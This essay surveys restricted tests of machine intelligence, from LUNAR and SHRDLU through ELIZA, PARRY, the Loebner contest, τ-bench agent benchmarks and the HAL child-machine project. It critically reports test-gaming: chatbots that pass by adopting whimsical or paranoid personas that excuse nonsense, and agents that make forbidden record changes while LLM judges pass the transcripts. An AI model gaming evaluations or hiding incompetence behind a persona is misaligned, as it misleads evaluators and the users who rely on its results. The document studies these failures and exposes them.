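LUNAR had a real trial on NASA's database of chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 rocks, which NASA wanted geologists to be able to search without learning a programming language. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) gives the example of a geologist who asks for the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks. The geologist shouldn't have to know that the database lists aluminium as AL2O3 and those rocks as TYPEAS. LUNAR had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and turned each question into a small program, which it ran on a table of 13,000 entries.

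Geologists tried an early version at a lunar science conference in 1971. They asked 111 questions, according to Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*. Woods reports the results in percentages, which come to roughly these numbers:

| Result | Share | Questions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Understood and answered correctly | 78% | 87 |
| Failed through clerical slips, such as dictionary errors | 12% | 13 |
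| Failed because the program could not parse or interpret the question | 10% | 11 |

The geologists could phrase their questions as they liked, without coaching. But the trial counted only questions about the contents of the database and excluded comparisons, which LUNAR couldn't yet handle. According to Vice, the program had much more trouble with questions from people who were not geologists. Those people were also asking about moon rocks, so LUNAR was limited partly by how specialists talk, as well as by subject.

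Woods also applied his method to new subjects, which Green's team had not done with theirs. He developed it for airline timetables, then applied it to the grammar his own program used, a database that nobody had designed for answering questions, and later to moon rocks. The method carried over, but people had to write vocabulary and rules for each new subject.

### Why the small worlds did not grow

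Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the laboratory where Winograd worked, called such subjects "micro-worlds". They admitted in 1970 that almost anything true of a micro-world would be false of the real one, but they planned to build a collection of them and learn how to use them together. The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, addressed to the US Defense Department's research agency, included plans for more powerful problem solving with SHRDLU, vision outside the blocks world, and the understanding of stories.

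Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, gave a reason to doubt that small worlds could be enlarged. In a damning 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, he blamed the field's disappointing results on the "combinatorial explosion". If a planner can choose among ten moves at each step, there are 10⁵ possible plans of five moves. If it can choose among a hundred, there are 10¹⁰, which take 100,000 times as long to search. Hints can shorten the search, but Lighthill thought that people had to supply them separately for each kind of problem. He counted SHRDLU among the few hopeful results, but a year later Winograd had stopped working on it and begun a new system on entirely different principles.

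In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that micro-worlds could not be joined to form the everyday world, because they are not pieces of it. He held that real specialised settings, such as business or the theatre, are variations on everyday life and take the rest of it for granted. A user could tell SHRDLU that the blue pyramid was his, and the program would then answer questions about what he owned. But Dreyfus took up a remark by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon that ownership, for SHRDLU, was only a label on an object. It had no connection with buying, lending, stealing or asking permission. Somebody could try to add a micro-world of trade, but trade involves promises, money, trust and bad manners, and each of those involves more, so there is no small, self-contained world of ownership to add.

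Winograd came to share much of this view. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), written with Fernando Flores, he gives the example of someone who asks if there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to someone who is thirsty. What counts as water depends on why the person is asking, and nobody can list all the possible reasons in advance. BASEBALL could leave "play" without a meaning only because its builders had already ruled out every other reason for asking.

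Both criticisms hold up well against the 1970s plan of writing down the facts of one small world after another, but they are less conclusive about machines in general. Developers instead train language models on text about nearly everything, then restrict them to one subject by giving them instructions.

### An agent and its customers

The best-known modern tests of this kind have the model work for a business. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), at the customer-service company Sierra, introduced *τ-bench* (tau-bench), in which the model acts as an agent, meaning it can operate software as well as talk. It works for a shop or an airline, with a rulebook and tools for reading and changing the company's records. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. There are 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

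One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves her more, but she also wants to know both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, refunds the right card, makes no other changes to the records, and both figures appear in its messages. The length and wording of the conversation don't affect the result.

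Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until each task had only one correct outcome, so a computer can compare the final database with the correct one and nobody has to judge the conversation. But an agent that returned the bottle without first asking Davis to confirm would break the shop's rules and still pass.

Reading the conversation is a worse way to grade an agent, however, because an agent can evidently sound competent while doing the wrong thing. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations from a later edition of the test and had a language model judge the transcripts. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the database check in only 56.2% of cases. In 11 conversations the agent made a change that the rules forbade, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A simple comparison of the changes the agent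 should have made with those it did make caught all 11.

### Succeeding every time

A shop that handles a million returns needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task repeatedly and measured pass^k, the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The estimate for each task is the fraction of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^1 is 75% and pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%.

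The measure distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent has a 75% chance of solving each task, while another always solves three tasks in four and never solves the fourth. Both average 75%, but if an agent must succeed on all eight attempts at a task, the first scores 10% and the second still scores 75%. A company could use the second agent by sending the requests it never solves to a person.

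In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its chance of solving a shop task eight times in a row (pass^8) was just under 25%. If it had had the same 61.2% chance on every task, that figure would have been about 2%, so it was fairly dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others. Newer tests require more successes in a row. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which also grades agents on the records they leave and requires twenty consecutive successes. An agent with a 95% chance on each attempt would pass only 36% of the time.

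### The scores of 2026

Models have since come close to solving some of these domains. The second edition, τ²-bench, added 114 telephone support tasks in which the customer also has to operate equipment, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). The best model on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* ranking, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 99.3%.

Some of the difficulty in the older domains came from mistakes in the tests. Princeton researchers warn on their leaderboard for *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 airline tasks had known faults, such as wrong answers or contradictory rules. The low airline scores of 2024 therefore probably understate what the models could do. The researchers also withdrew one agent's results because its instructions included examples from *TAU-bench Airline*. People can check every answer in a limited domain, but they also need to check the answer key. Sierra has since corrected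 many tasks, and its 2026 release, *τ³-Bench*, reported that the best text agents scored about 85% on the older domains.

The banking domain, new in 2026, is much harder. Instead of getting a short rulebook, the agent has to search 698 documents, and some of the tools it needs are described only there. A typical task depends on about 19 documents and takes nine or ten actions. When Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) introduced the domain in *τ-Knowledge*, the best agent solved 25.5% of the tasks, and none solved more than 13.4% in all four attempts. Even when the agents received exactly the documents they needed, the best score was 39.7%, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. By December 2026, nine months later, the top model on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max, had reached 51.3%, about twice the original best score. Two other models were within a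 point of it.

### What a pass shows about other subjects

Competence in one domain is more like a necessary condition for general AI, whereas passing Turing's game is at most a sufficient condition for thinking. A system that can do what people can do should be able to serve customers at a bank, so failing a sound test of such ordinary work is evidence against a claim to generality. Passing one such test is only weak evidence of generality, because the system may be able to do little else.

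How much a pass shows also depends on where the system's ability came from. SHRDLU's success showed nothing about other subjects, since all its knowledge was about blocks. A language model has already learned about many subjects in training. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o without the rulebook, its shop score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so it was relying mostly on common sense about shops. On the airline tasks, which had more arbitrary rules, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The shop score was therefore evidence of broad familiarity with everyday business, but only weak evidence that the model could learn unfamiliar rules.

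Agents also do much worse by voice than by text when given the same tasks, with background noise and interruptions added. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, still well below the 85% for text. Another limit is that the customers are simulated. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared human and simulated customers on 165 τ-bench tasks and found that they behaved differently. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports another criticism, that the tests cover too few kinds of business to show how well a model generalises.

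Adding more domains partly answers that criticism. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks in nine areas of business. They succeeded on between 64% and 84% of the tasks, a respectable result for systems that nobody had rebuilt for each area. The leading systems had similar totals, but their reliability differed sharply from one area to another, so a system's good score in one area was a poor guide to its score in another.

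Everyday life is harder to confine to a limited subject, as Dreyfus would have expected. ShellBench, a test from November 2026, gives agents personal tasks with emails, calendars, receipts and outdated information. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time, something people rarely need explicit rules to notice.

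The builders of the early programs had to write a new dictionary and new rules for each subject, and a general system should be able to do this itself. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested this in *τ^τ-Bench*. They gave AI models a company's jumbled records, a simulated client to question and a budget, and asked them to build a finished customer-service agent. They also changed every figure in the airline and shop rules, in case the models remembered the published ones. Agents built by the best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9% of the trials, compared with 82.2% for a reference version by human experts. The models searched the records for keywords instead of reading them, and hardly asked the client anything.

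## Imitating a person on one subject

A customer-service agent can sound mechanical as long as it refunds the right card. Other researchers also limited the subject but kept Turing's aim of having the machine pass as a person. A Turing test that limits the subject or style of the conversation is called a restricted Turing test. Whether it is a sensible, easier stage on the way to Turing's full test depends largely on which person the program imitates, because some people can talk nonsense without anyone doubting that they are human.

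### The psychiatrist

ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, needed very little understanding of language to keep a conversation going. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method by imagining a foreigner who knows only a few words of English but wants to seem interested. Someone tells him, "It seems that you hate me." He recognises only "you" and "me", so he divides the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". He drops the first part and puts the third into a ready-made question, "What makes you think I hate you?" He doesn't need to know what "hate" means, and the question would work just as well with "admire" or "owe money to".

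ELIZA did this with a dictionary of keywords. Each keyword had its own templates for dividing up a sentence, and each template had its own frames for the reply. The program scanned the message from left to right and dropped a keyword if it found one with a higher rank. It cut the message at commas and full stops, so it only worked on a single phrase. The keywords and templates formed a separate "script", which users could rewrite, and by 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German.

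Weizenbaum chose a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can hold a conversation while appearing to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum added that the programmer didn't need to store any facts about the real world, since speakers themselves made the replies seem plausible. He also noted that speakers would not defend the illusion of being understood "against all odds".

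Joseph Weizenbaum hoped that explaining how ELIZA worked would lead people to see it as a curiosity rather than as intelligent. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he never intended it as a chatbot and that it became famous as one by accident.

### The patient

PARRY, a program by the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, imitated a male patient with paranoia. Unlike ELIZA, it kept track of something like a mood. It checked each message for phrases that Colby's team had classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. "You are mentally ill" counted as an insult and raised a variable called anger. A threat of electric shock raised fear, and mistrust rose with either. Friendly or neutral messages lowered all three. PARRY then picked a prepared reply to suit the topic and the three levels. If it recognised nothing in the message, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current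 topic or started a new one.

In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (1971), Colby, Hilf and colleagues had eight psychiatrists interview the program PARRY and a hospital patient by teletype and rate each for paranoia from 0 to 9. The interviews with the patient lasted 30 to 40 minutes. The team did not tell the psychiatrists that one of the two might be a program. Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts. Of all 41 psychiatrists, 20 gave the patient the higher final rating, 15 gave it to PARRY, and 6 rated the two equally. A member of the team helped PARRY slightly by correcting the psychiatrists' spelling before their messages reached it.

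The interviewers' comments also show how much the role helped. One psychiatrist asked PARRY "How do you mean?" and it replied "Shouldn't I be?" He concluded that his question hadn't worked very well. Later, when an answer about gangsters did not follow from his question, he suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. By then he was rating the patient 9 out of 9 for paranoia. Three clinicians who tried early versions had instead diagnosed brain damage, a diagnosis that Colby's team traced to the program's poor grasp of English.

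The next experiment was closer to Turing's game. Eight psychiatrists again interviewed a patient and PARRY without knowing about the program. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and 100 members of a computer scientists' society, and asked them which interview was with the program. Of the 41 psychiatrists who replied, 21 were right (51%), as were 32 of the 67 computer scientists who replied (48%). Both rates are about what guessing would produce. With only 41 replies, though, the true rate for psychiatrists could plausibly lie between about 36% and 66%.

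These judges were experts, but they couldn't ask questions. They read transcripts from doctors who did not suspect they were interviewing a program and had asked only the questions doctors usually ask. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if people who knew both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews.

Weizenbaum responded with a parody, reprinted in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994). He announced a program that simulated infantile autism by responding exactly as he claimed autistic patients do, "that is, not at all". It could run on a typewriter with no computer attached. The parody relies on a caricature of autism, but Weizenbaum was right that if builders may choose whom their machine imitates, they can choose someone whose behaviour it already matches.

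Unlike the typewriter, PARRY reproduced something about paranoia. Colby's team made a strongly paranoid version and a weakly paranoid one, and psychiatrists rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patients and the weak version as less paranoid. But the experiment could not show that PARRY understood what the doctors typed, because a failure to understand looked like a symptom of paranoia.

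### The first Loebner contest

The next trial to attract wide attention allowed its judges to ask questions. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted Turing test and a smaller prize each year for the best attempt. In *Why a Loebner Prize* he explained that AI scientists and philosophers had discussed the test for decades without anyone trying it. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the first contest, held at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee, which included Weizenbaum and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, was a referee.

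The committee knew that no program had any chance in Turing's original game, so it added two restrictions. Each conversation had to stay on one announced topic, and it had to be natural, which meant that judges could not use "trickery or guile" and had to respond as they would to another person. The committee recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computing. *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) reports that the interviewers had applicants chat with ELIZA on a laptop with no wires connecting it to anything. More than half of the applicants then said that they had been talking to a human.

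Quine told The Harvard Crimson (1991) just before the contest that he didn't think the programs would fool anybody. He expected a machine to pass the restricted test eventually, but never the unrestricted one.

The committee had planned for ten judges to talk for about fifteen minutes with each of ten hidden parties, six programs and four people. On the day, three of the computers rented for the human participants did not work. After almost two hours of attempted repairs, the committee went ahead with only two people and cut each conversation to about seven minutes to meet the press's deadlines. The programs' topics included Burgundy wines, dry martinis and second-grade school subjects, while the two people talked about Shakespeare and women's clothing.

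To choose a winner among the six programs, each judge ranked all eight parties from least to most human, then drew a line in the ranking between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The committee had told the judges to expect at least two of each. The program with the best average rank would win, and the lines were for information only.

The two people had the best average ranks. The winning program, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, came third with the topic "whimsical conversation". Five of the ten judges thought it was human. Two thought the same of a program by Colby that discussed relationship problems, and one of a program that posed as a seven-year-old girl. The judges made eight errors in sixty verdicts on programs, so they recognised a machine 87% of the time.

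But the judges were right about Weintraub's program only half the time. Turing had forecast that by 2000 judges would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, so if we ignore the two restrictions, the program met his forecast nine years early. The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992) announced that computers had "made history". Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened to sue him.

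Some judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare expert, for a machine. Shieber counts three such judges, and Seibel counts two. At least one judge reasoned that no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

### Why whimsy could not be caught out

PC Therapist worked much as ELIZA had, with a large stock of quotations added. When a judge accused it of making things difficult and added "aren't you?", it repeated his sentence with the pronouns changed, ending with "aren't i?" It also made typing errors and corrected them, letter by letter, on the judge's screen. Another program tried this but typed its correction ten times faster than any human could. Computer experts had no trouble telling the programs from the people, but Weizenbaum said he was "disturbed" by how easily the programs had fooled some of the judges.

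Shieber pointed out that whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic. A program that talks about Burgundy can get facts about Burgundy wrong, but when a whimsical program ignores a question or contradicts itself, that counts as whimsy. If it happens to produce an apt remark, the judge gives it credit for wit. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program, and Weintraub could not think of a way the rules allowed. He suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, which the rules forbade as trickery, and asking the same question several times, which was also against the rules.

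Shieber called the strategy "parry's finesse", after Colby's program. It is a way of gaming the test, that is, passing without the ability the test was meant to detect. It also takes little work, because the programmer improves the excuse for bad answers instead of the answers. Epstein told Discover (1992) that society is very tolerant of "wise men, poets, the mentally ill" and accepts them as human even when they talk nonsense.

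A persona that excuses odd answers does not always convince judges. When asked to talk about math, the seven-year-old, Lori, replied "Acts are the way we make changes", and only one judge in ten believed she was human. The chatbot Eugene Goostman later posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, and GPT-4.5 was also playing a persona when it passed a Turing test in 2025.

Shieber suspected that the scoring had added to the errors. The judges had been told to expect at least two people, and after the equipment failure there were exactly two. A judge who took one of them for a machine therefore had to count a program as human to reach two. Epstein replied that two judges had ignored the instruction and counted only one participant as human. He added that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above one or both of the real people, and that the instructions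 could have forced a judge to make this mistake in only two cases.

Shieber answered that it was hardly reassuring if judges ignored their instructions, that whimsy explained the high rankings, and that he had suspected one or two forced errors all along. Epstein is right that the scoring cannot explain most of the errors, since it forced at most two of the eight. But his reply does little to defend the contest as a test of machines, because it shows that three judges found a program built on ELIZA's tricks more human than an actual person.

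### Limiting the subject but not the task

Restricting the topics also caused trouble. The committee and its referees tried to work out what someone might naturally ask a stranger on an aeroplane. "Are there any zoos in Washington?" seemed acceptable, but "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?" was clearly a trick. A question about marmosets in the Washington zoo might be about Washington or about marmosets, and one referee wanted to exclude it. During the contest a judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". While the referees worried about whether this was still a question about Shakespeare, she replied "His brooding" and changed the subject back.

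Shieber thought the problem was that the committee had limited the subject without limiting the task. BASEBALL and the customer-service agents have a limited subject and a limited task, so their builders know what counts as correct performance. Natural conversation about martinis is hardly a smaller task than natural conversation in general, since it can lead to parties, marriages or the governor of New York. Shieber compared the restriction to designing a calculating machine that multiplies only even numbers, which would be no easier to build.

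He concluded that the contest rewarded shallow tricks, and contrasted it with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight. In 1992 the number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again, this time with the topic "men vs. women". The organisers kept the format. Education Week (1994) reported that the topics in a later contest included abortion, custom cars and pets, and that referees still walked around the room to keep the judges on topic.

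### A serious conversation

Doug Lenat, who was trying to give a computer common sense by entering millions of everyday facts, dismissed the first contest, in Boston, almost entirely. He told Discover that restricting the questions makes it harder "to tell if something is actually intelligent". He was right about that contest, but the ban on trickery probably did more harm than the limit on subjects. A judge who knows Burgundy can expose a bluffer by asking narrower and narrower questions, if the rules allow it. As Shieber notes, Dennett had warned in 1985 that tacit restrictions on judges' questions often lead people to drastically overestimate existing computer systems.

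In *Meaning, Significance and Methods of Natural Language Processing (NLP)*, University of Rochester course notes he wrote some time after 2007, the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert proposed restricting the contestants instead of the judges. Judges would decide whether each contestant could hold "a serious, cooperative conversation" and disqualify any that persisted in "jocular blather" or in pursuing its own topics. Schubert thought that jokes easily fool lay judges because the public expects computers to be literal-minded, like Data in *Star Trek*, and cannot imagine a frivolous one. He compared conversations with the Loebner winners of 1997 and 2007 and saw no sign of progress.

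Schubert's rule would have disqualified PC Therapist for its jokes, and probably PARRY for returning to the subject of gangsters. It would also disqualify some people. Colby and colleagues had found in informal trials that ordinary judges could not tell a human who joked around from a program with limited understanding of language. Excluding such people is reasonable, since a judge can't compare the machine with a person who won't answer questions.

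The rule doesn't exclude ELIZA, though, because a psychiatrist who asks a patient to say more about her father is being serious and seems cooperative. To exclude ELIZA, the judges would have to require a cooperative partner to answer questions too, and the contestants would then need the knowledge to answer them.

### An expert as the judge

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had spent his career on expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists in one narrow area. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he argued that Turing's game mainly tests breadth, which would require an enormous store of everyday knowledge. He proposed testing the quality of reasoning in a few fields instead.

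The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, for example astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field the machine plays against a member of the US National Academy, and another member from the same field is the judge. The judge, who doesn't know which player is which, sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as she might with a colleague. The players can use the jargon of the field, so the machine does not need a full command of ordinary English. Different pairs of Academy members can repeat the game to improve the statistics.

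The machine passes if the judge in at least one of the three fields cannot reliably tell it from the human. Feigenbaum modelled this on a challenge from the computer scientist Jim Gray, who had asked for a machine that wins Turing's game 30% of the time.

The table shows how the four tests differ in their settings.

| Setting | PARRY transcripts (1972) | Loebner contest (1991) | Schubert's amended test | Feigenbaum test (2003) |
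|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A psychiatric interview | One announced topic per party | Any | Three fields of science, engineering or medicine |
| Length | One finished interview | About seven minutes | As long as the judge likes | Open, with repeated rounds |
| Judge | Psychiatrists or computer scientists | Members of the public | Open | An Academy member from the field |
| Comparison | A patient with paranoia | Two people among eight parties | Several people | Another Academy member from the field |
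| Pass mark | Judges do no better than chance | None; the best average rank won | Judges generally have difficulty identifying the machine | One judge in three cannot choose reliably |
| Permitted questions | None | Natural remarks on the topic, without "trickery or guile" | Any; contestants must be serious and cooperative | Problems, questions and requests for explanations |

Feigenbaum's judge is much harder to fool than the Boston judges. She can ask anything within her field, and evasive answers would stand out in a technical discussion. She is also unlikely to mistake an expert for a computer, as some of the Boston judges did with Cynthia Clay, because she knows how much an expert can know.

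The pass mark is weaker than it looks, because Feigenbaum did not specify the number of rounds or what counts as choosing reliably. Suppose each judge plays ten rounds and must be right at least nine times. That is a normal standard of proof, since a judge who guesses has about a 5.5% chance of being right eight or more times and about a 1% chance of being right nine or more times. If each judge can correctly identify the machine four times in five, each has only a 38% chance of reaching nine out of ten. The chance that all three do so is about 5%, so the machine passes about 95% of the time even though every judge can usually identify it. If each judge played a hundred rounds, 59 right answers would be enough to make guessing unlikely, and the same machine would almost certainly fail. But with a different pair of Academy members in each round, that would require a great many members.

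Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of Feigenbaum's test. In the Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, the judges chose their own questions and also talked to a hidden human, but they were not specialists examining it in their own field. The olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving that Chen and colleagues cite test expert ability, but they don't involve an expert questioning a machine and a human colleague and then having to say which is which.

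A machine could also fail Feigenbaum's test by being too good. He noted that a judge would easily recognise an "ultraintelligent" computer, because it would offer solutions and theories that no human had yet reached. Turing's machine had to get sums wrong deliberately for much the same reason. Anyone using the test as a milestone would therefore need to ask the judge how she recognised the machine. A machine that made mistakes no expert would make has not reached the milestone, but one that solved a problem that had defeated the whole field has surpassed it.

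Feigenbaum proposed that people encode a beginner's textbook by hand and that a program then learn the rest of the field by reading, with people supplying no more than a tenth of the new knowledge. The final goal was to pass his test, but the program could show progress earlier by matching a human who had finished a college major, then a master's degree, then a doctorate.

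## Stages taken from child development

Feigenbaum's intermediate grades began with a college graduate, who has already learned to talk, read and get along with people. Other researchers start with infants. Children learn to talk in much the same order, from single words to pairs of words to sentences, so researchers can use that sequence instead of inventing one. Psychologists have also measured what is typical at each age. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) recounts that in 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon produced a test for French schoolchildren with norms for every age. A tester could then say that an eight-year-old was performing like a typical ten-year-old. In people, at least, the stages of childhood routinely lead to general intelligence, while a series of board games might not.

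### Turing's child machine

At the end of his 1950 paper, Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly because this might save labour. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate he estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to program a machine for the imitation game. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be short. He thought teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. If one child machine learned badly, the experimenter would alter it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, but expected it to go faster because an experimenter can look for the cause of a weakness.

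The teaching would rely partly on punishments, which would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and rewards, which would make it more likely to. Turing saw that this is a slow way to teach, because a yes or a no carries little information. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher therefore also needs a way to tell the pupil things directly.

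Turing tried to teach such a machine himself. Proudfoot's *Child machines* describes Turing's design, which started with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled tentative instructions and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. He had no suitable computer, so a person had to carry out the rules with pencil and paper. The machine learned very slowly, and Turing called the result disappointing.

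Turing also changed his mind about whether a machine without a body could learn to talk. In 1948 he thought learning languages depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion". By 1950 he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education needs only some means of two-way communication. He still thought it worth trying to teach a machine with good sense organs by pointing things out and naming them.

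A few researchers took up the idea. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger wrote a program at Cambridge that learned which simulated shops stocked which goods, so it could go straight to the right shop the next time. In the 1990s human teachers helped Rodney Brooks's robot Cog learn to reach for objects and play with toys. Around 2000 a company in Israel tried to raise a child machine purely by typing to it, and checked its progress against norms for children's language.

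### HAL

The company Artificial Intelligence NV planned to spend ten years producing a program that could pass the Turing test. It named the program HAL, after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Anat Treister-Goren, a neurolinguist, trained HAL, and Jason Hutchens led the scientists who wrote its learning algorithms. In their 2001 workshop paper *Creating AI*, Treister-Goren and Hutchens explain that they followed the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that children learn language like any other skill, through imitation and reinforcement. They therefore gave HAL no grammar or facts.

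HAL started with only the characters on a keyboard. It consisted mainly of two statistical models. A prediction model estimated which symbol was likely to come next in the conversation. On its own, a model like this produces text that resembles English but has little to do with what the other person typed, so HAL also had a reward model, which estimated which output was most likely to earn the trainer's approval. HAL's replies were a compromise between the two.

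The trainer showed approval or disapproval by editing HAL's replies. If HAL typed "ball juice" when she expected "ball please", she would backspace over "juice" and type "please". The screen showed the characters she had accepted in blue, those she had deleted in red, and her own in green. HAL treated the blue characters as rewarded and the switch from blue to red as punished, since that was where the reply had gone wrong. This largely solves Turing's problem with the poem, because the pupil sees the right answer along with the punishment.

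HAL also built its own vocabulary out of characters. It could join two symbols into a new one, so that "b" and "a" became "ba", and further joins produced whole words. It could learn half a dozen words this way from one page of dialogue. It could also put two symbols into a class, so that what it had learned about a common word would help it with a rare one. If a join or a class turned out to be a mistake, HAL could split it. Treister-Goren and Hutchens kept the details of the algorithms secret, so no one else could repeat the work.

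The training team took its targets from research on children. A child's vocabulary and mean length of utterance (the average number of words or word parts per utterance) both grow with age. Speech therapists already used such measures to assess children with delayed language. Treister-Goren trained HAL towards the next target and told the researchers which abilities it seemed to lack, and they revised the program.

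### One reader and one transcript

A professional psycholinguist read an unedited transcript of HAL talking to its trainer and concluded that HAL conversed like a 15-month-old. HAL used about ten words, mostly nouns such as "ball", "bunny" and "juice", and seemed to understand about sixty. Its mean length of utterance was 1.5. Treister-Goren and Hutchens announced that HAL had passed the Turing test at that level. The BBC reported that it had fooled experts into believing it was human (Chen 2001, *Computer babbles like a baby*).

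The experiment did not show that HAL could be mistaken for a child. Treister-Goren and Hutchens call the psycholinguist "unsuspecting", but they also write that somebody had made her aware that HAL was a program. If she knew that, she could hardly have mistaken it for a child. She also had no child's transcript to compare with HAL's, whereas Colby and Hilf's judges each had a real patient's interview to compare with PARRY's.

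The psycholinguist estimated an age, as she might for a child in a clinic. This is a sensible thing to ask of an expert, but one expert's reading of one transcript doesn't show whether a colleague would have said ten months or two years, or whether HAL's other conversations were as good. Treister-Goren and Hutchens do not explain how they chose the transcript. Half of it also came from the trainer, who knew better than anyone what HAL could handle.

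The psycholinguist also read more into the transcript than it contained. When the trainer asked HAL to say "book", it typed "block", and she explained that the two words sound alike to a small child, although HAL had never heard a sound. The figure of sixty understood words is no better supported, because it rests on HAL's having replied relevantly to messages that used at least that many. When the trainer asked for the ball, HAL typed "ball". A toddler who understood would hand over the ball, or clutch it and refuse. A program that picked a noun out of the trainer's message and repeated it would have done as well as HAL.

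Babies are easy for a program to imitate for the same reason as Colby's patient with paranoia. A reader who expects babbling will not count it as a mistake.

Harnad, who thought that only a robot could pass a proper Turing test, objected to the idea of a test for infants. The company had told reporters that HAL had passed an "Infant Turing Test", and one of them asked for his opinion. Harnad (2001) replied that no such test exists, any more than there is one for worms or monkeys, because the Turing test requires a machine to do everything a person can do. He granted that researchers may have to build "toy" models of infants, such as HAL, before they can design an adult, but he thought the finished machine might never have to be a child.

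### Ten years to adulthood

HAL's next milestone was the language of an 18-month-old. In an extract Treister-Goren and Hutchens published, HAL and the trainer plan a trip to the park, and HAL types "take car bye bye". When she agrees to bring some bananas, HAL adds "monkeys eat bananas", a phrase it had kept from an earlier conversation about the zoo. By then, the trainer rarely had to correct HAL. Reuters reported in *Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult* (2001) that HAL had a vocabulary of 50 words and understood about 200.

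Hutchens told Reuters that HAL would need about a decade to get from a toddler's language to an adult's. Jack Dunietz, who ran the company, told the BBC that by 2010 computers like HAL would be talking naturally with people while managing switchboards and planning schedules.

Readers of an online mailing list were sceptical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about AI, guessed that HAL's babblings were "every bit as dumb as they appear" and would not scale up. Allsop (2001), in *Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult*, agreed, noting that the difference between 18 months and four years is enormous. He would believe in HAL if it reached the level of a four-year-old, and he thought the company ought to know within a year or two.

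Allsop had noticed that stages allow a forecast to be checked early. A forecast of adult conversation in 2011 can't be checked until 2011, but a program on course for it should be talking like a four-year-old well before then. There is no sign that HAL ever did, and it had not reached adult conversation when the ten years ended. The blog post *megahal jason hutchens and ai ltd nv* (2010) reports that Hutchens left the company in 2001. The blogger searched for later results of the training programme and found none, and the company's website offered a chatbot that talked much like ELIZA.

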